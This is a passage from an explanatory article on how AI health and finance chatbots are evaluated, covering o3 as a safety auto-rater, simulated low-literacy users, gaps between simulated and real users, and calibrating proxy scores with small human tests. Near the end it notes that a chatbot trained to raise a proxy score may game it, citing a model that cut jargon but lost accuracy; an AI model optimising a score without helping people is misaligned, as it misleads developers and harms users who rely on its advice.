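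The researchers recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or finance. These professionals invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability and described each one with 14 facts, such as income and health. The rater was OpenAI's o3, not a person. It scored every answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with the full description. These are the scores averaged across the three models:

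| What o3 knew | Health advice | Finance advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User has low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User has medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User has high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. A developer who used only the scores given without user information would have concluded that the advice was safe, although o3 rated it unsafe for the most vulnerable users.

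In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could solve this problem by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five of the 14 facts to each question before the models answered it. For highly vulnerable users, this raised the safety score from about 3 to almost 4, but the scores with and without the full description still differed by about one point.

Some of the remaining gap may be because o3 still had at least nine facts that the chatbot lacked. Giving the chatbot all 14 facts would show whether it lacks information or fails to use it.

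It made no significant difference whether the researchers used the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant to safety or those that users said they were most likely to mention. The top five facts on each list overlapped by an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for finance. In practice, users might mention fewer of these facts, because they were choosing from a list that someone writing to a chatbot doesn't have. In the Oxford trial, people often left out important symptoms at first.

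The researchers did not check o3's scores against human experts. A model might give a lower score whenever it reads that someone is vulnerable, even if the advice is suitable. To test this, a doctor could write an answer specifically for the 17-year-old. If o3 also gave that answer a 3, its scores for vulnerable users would be too harsh. The general finding is still plausible, because nobody can tell whether advice is safe for a particular person without knowing something about them.

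### Simulated users with low literacy

Because people with low literacy are hard to recruit, several teams have simulated them. In *DischargeSim* (2025), simulated patients with low or high health literacy discuss 49 hospital discharge notes, and each note comes with multiple-choice questions. *DischargeBench* runs its virtual patients on Meta's Llama 3.3 and varies their education separately from their health literacy. This is sensible because a well-educated person can still know little about medicine.

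Researchers usually validate these simulations by checking that the model keeps to its role. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), annotators compared simulated patients' statements with their assigned medical histories. Across 100 conversations, 96% to 99% of the medical details were accurate, including 98.4% for patients with limited health literacy. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three PhD students in health informatics rated how well the simulated user matched its assigned profile in 100 conversations.

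These checks can catch a simulated patient who forgets which illness they have, but they can't show whether a real person with low literacy would misunderstand the same sentences as the simulated patient. A PhD student can judge whether a conversation fits their idea of low literacy, but that idea may be wrong in the same way as the model's.

*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) gives several reasons to expect such errors. The paper is about reading charts, but much of the argument also applies to advice. A model told to have low literacy produces text that resembles descriptions of people who struggle to read, without having any difficulty itself. People who can't read a chart seldom write about the experience, so the model has few good examples to learn from. Its mistakes may also be more coherent than those of real readers, and it may rely on stereotypes, such as assuming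 that anyone who struggles with charts has little education. Panda recommends simulated readers for early design work and quick comparisons but not for a final evaluation.

Several comparisons with real people, including the one in the Oxford trial, support this caution, although they concern users in general. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. The AI agents also appeared more successful with simulated users than they were with people.

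In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated users represent some people better than others. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o agent to handle retail tasks, such as changing an order. The researchers chose 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100% across tasks and averaged 50%.

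The agent's average success rate with Americans was 45%, which seems close to its average with simulated users, but the two rates differed by an average of 15 percentage points when tasks were grouped by difficulty. With Americans, the agent succeeded in 31% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated users, but in only 39% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with them.

Some of this is a selection effect. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so a task that the agent failed five times by bad luck would count as impossible. But everyone did tasks from the same set, so selection can't easily explain why the gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points). The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than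 with speakers of Standard American English (51%). A company that tested only with simulated users could have missed this difference.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. When the researchers changed only the model playing the user, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A difference of a few points between two chatbots could therefore mean little if their developers used different simulators.

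The best evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When simulated users had detailed profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. That is good enough to help find the weakest chatbots. However, the profiles came from people the researchers had already observed, and a model can't supply a realistic profile for a group that nobody has studied.

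### The cost and delay of testing people

Some developers object that human trials are too slow and expensive to keep up with AI. The models in the Oxford trial were out of date when the results came out. An auto-rater can score thousands of answers from a new model on the day it is released.

The objection is strongest against large trials. Paying people to rate or read answers can be fairly cheap. Kumar's team paid 161 people $8 an hour for a task that typically took 21 minutes, or about $450 in total. Staff time, ethical review and recruitment add to the cost, and experts are more expensive. Szymanski's team gave each dietitian and psychologist a $75 gift card. Following people for months to see whether they benefit costs much more, and extra funding can't shorten the follow-up.

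Results also go out of date at different speeds. A particular model's score may be obsolete within months. Findings about people last longer, such as that readers' confidence is a poor guide to their comprehension. The relationship between a proxy score and results from people probably falls in between, so researchers can use small, repeated tests on people to calibrate the proxy.

Suppose a company has an auto-rater's scores for 10,000 answers. It picks 400 of them at random, shows each to a different person and tests whether they can say what to do next. It can then estimate how people would do on all 10,000:

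estimate = people's average on the 400 + b × (auto-rater's average on all 10,000 − its average on the 400)

Here b is how much people's results tend to rise when the auto-rater's score rises by one point. If 60% of people pass, b is 0.5, and the auto-rater's average is 78 on the 400 answers and 80 on all of them, the estimate is 61%. The method starts from people's results and uses the auto-rater's scores to adjust for the sample being slightly harder than average.

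The benefit depends on the correlation, r, between the auto-rater's scores and people's results. With a large number of automatic scores, the number of people needed for a given precision falls by a factor of about 1 − r²:

| Correlation with people's results | People needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.16 | 390 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 76 |

In one comparison, the Flesch-Kincaid formula had a correlation of 0.16 with readers' ratings. A correlation that low would barely reduce the number of people needed, while one of 0.7, like that in *SimulatorArena*, would nearly halve it. Both figures are correlations with ratings, but the correlation with what people understand or do could be lower.

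*KnowledgeGain* (2026) applies a similar idea to science news. People answered questions before and after reading an article. The researchers then built simulated readers that answer from background knowledge, read the article, form a short memory of it and answer again without the text. They adjusted the simulation until the spread of its results matched the spread in the human results. The calibrated simulation can estimate how much readers would learn from many more articles, though the researchers don't intend it to replace human tests.

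A calibrated proxy score can become unreliable. If a developer trains a chatbot to raise the score, the chatbot may learn to do so without helping anyone, as one model in the simplification research used less jargon but lost accuracy. A new model may also fail in ways the old one didn't. The company should therefore repeat the human test with each major release, using some of the same questions to track changes and some that the developer hasn't seen.

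A small test can detect only large differences. If 60 of 100 people pass, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A test of that size could reveal that a new version confuses many more users, but it could not measure a three-point improvement. Combining four such tests would halve the margin if the true pass rate stayed about the same.

The calibration also needs to include the people for whom the automated score is least accurate. If an auto-rater is accurate for college graduates but too optimistic about people with low literacy, a correction based mostly on graduates will leave that error in place. Recruiting people with low literacy through clinics, libraries or adult education classes would take longer than using an online panel, but a company could pay the same group to test each new release.
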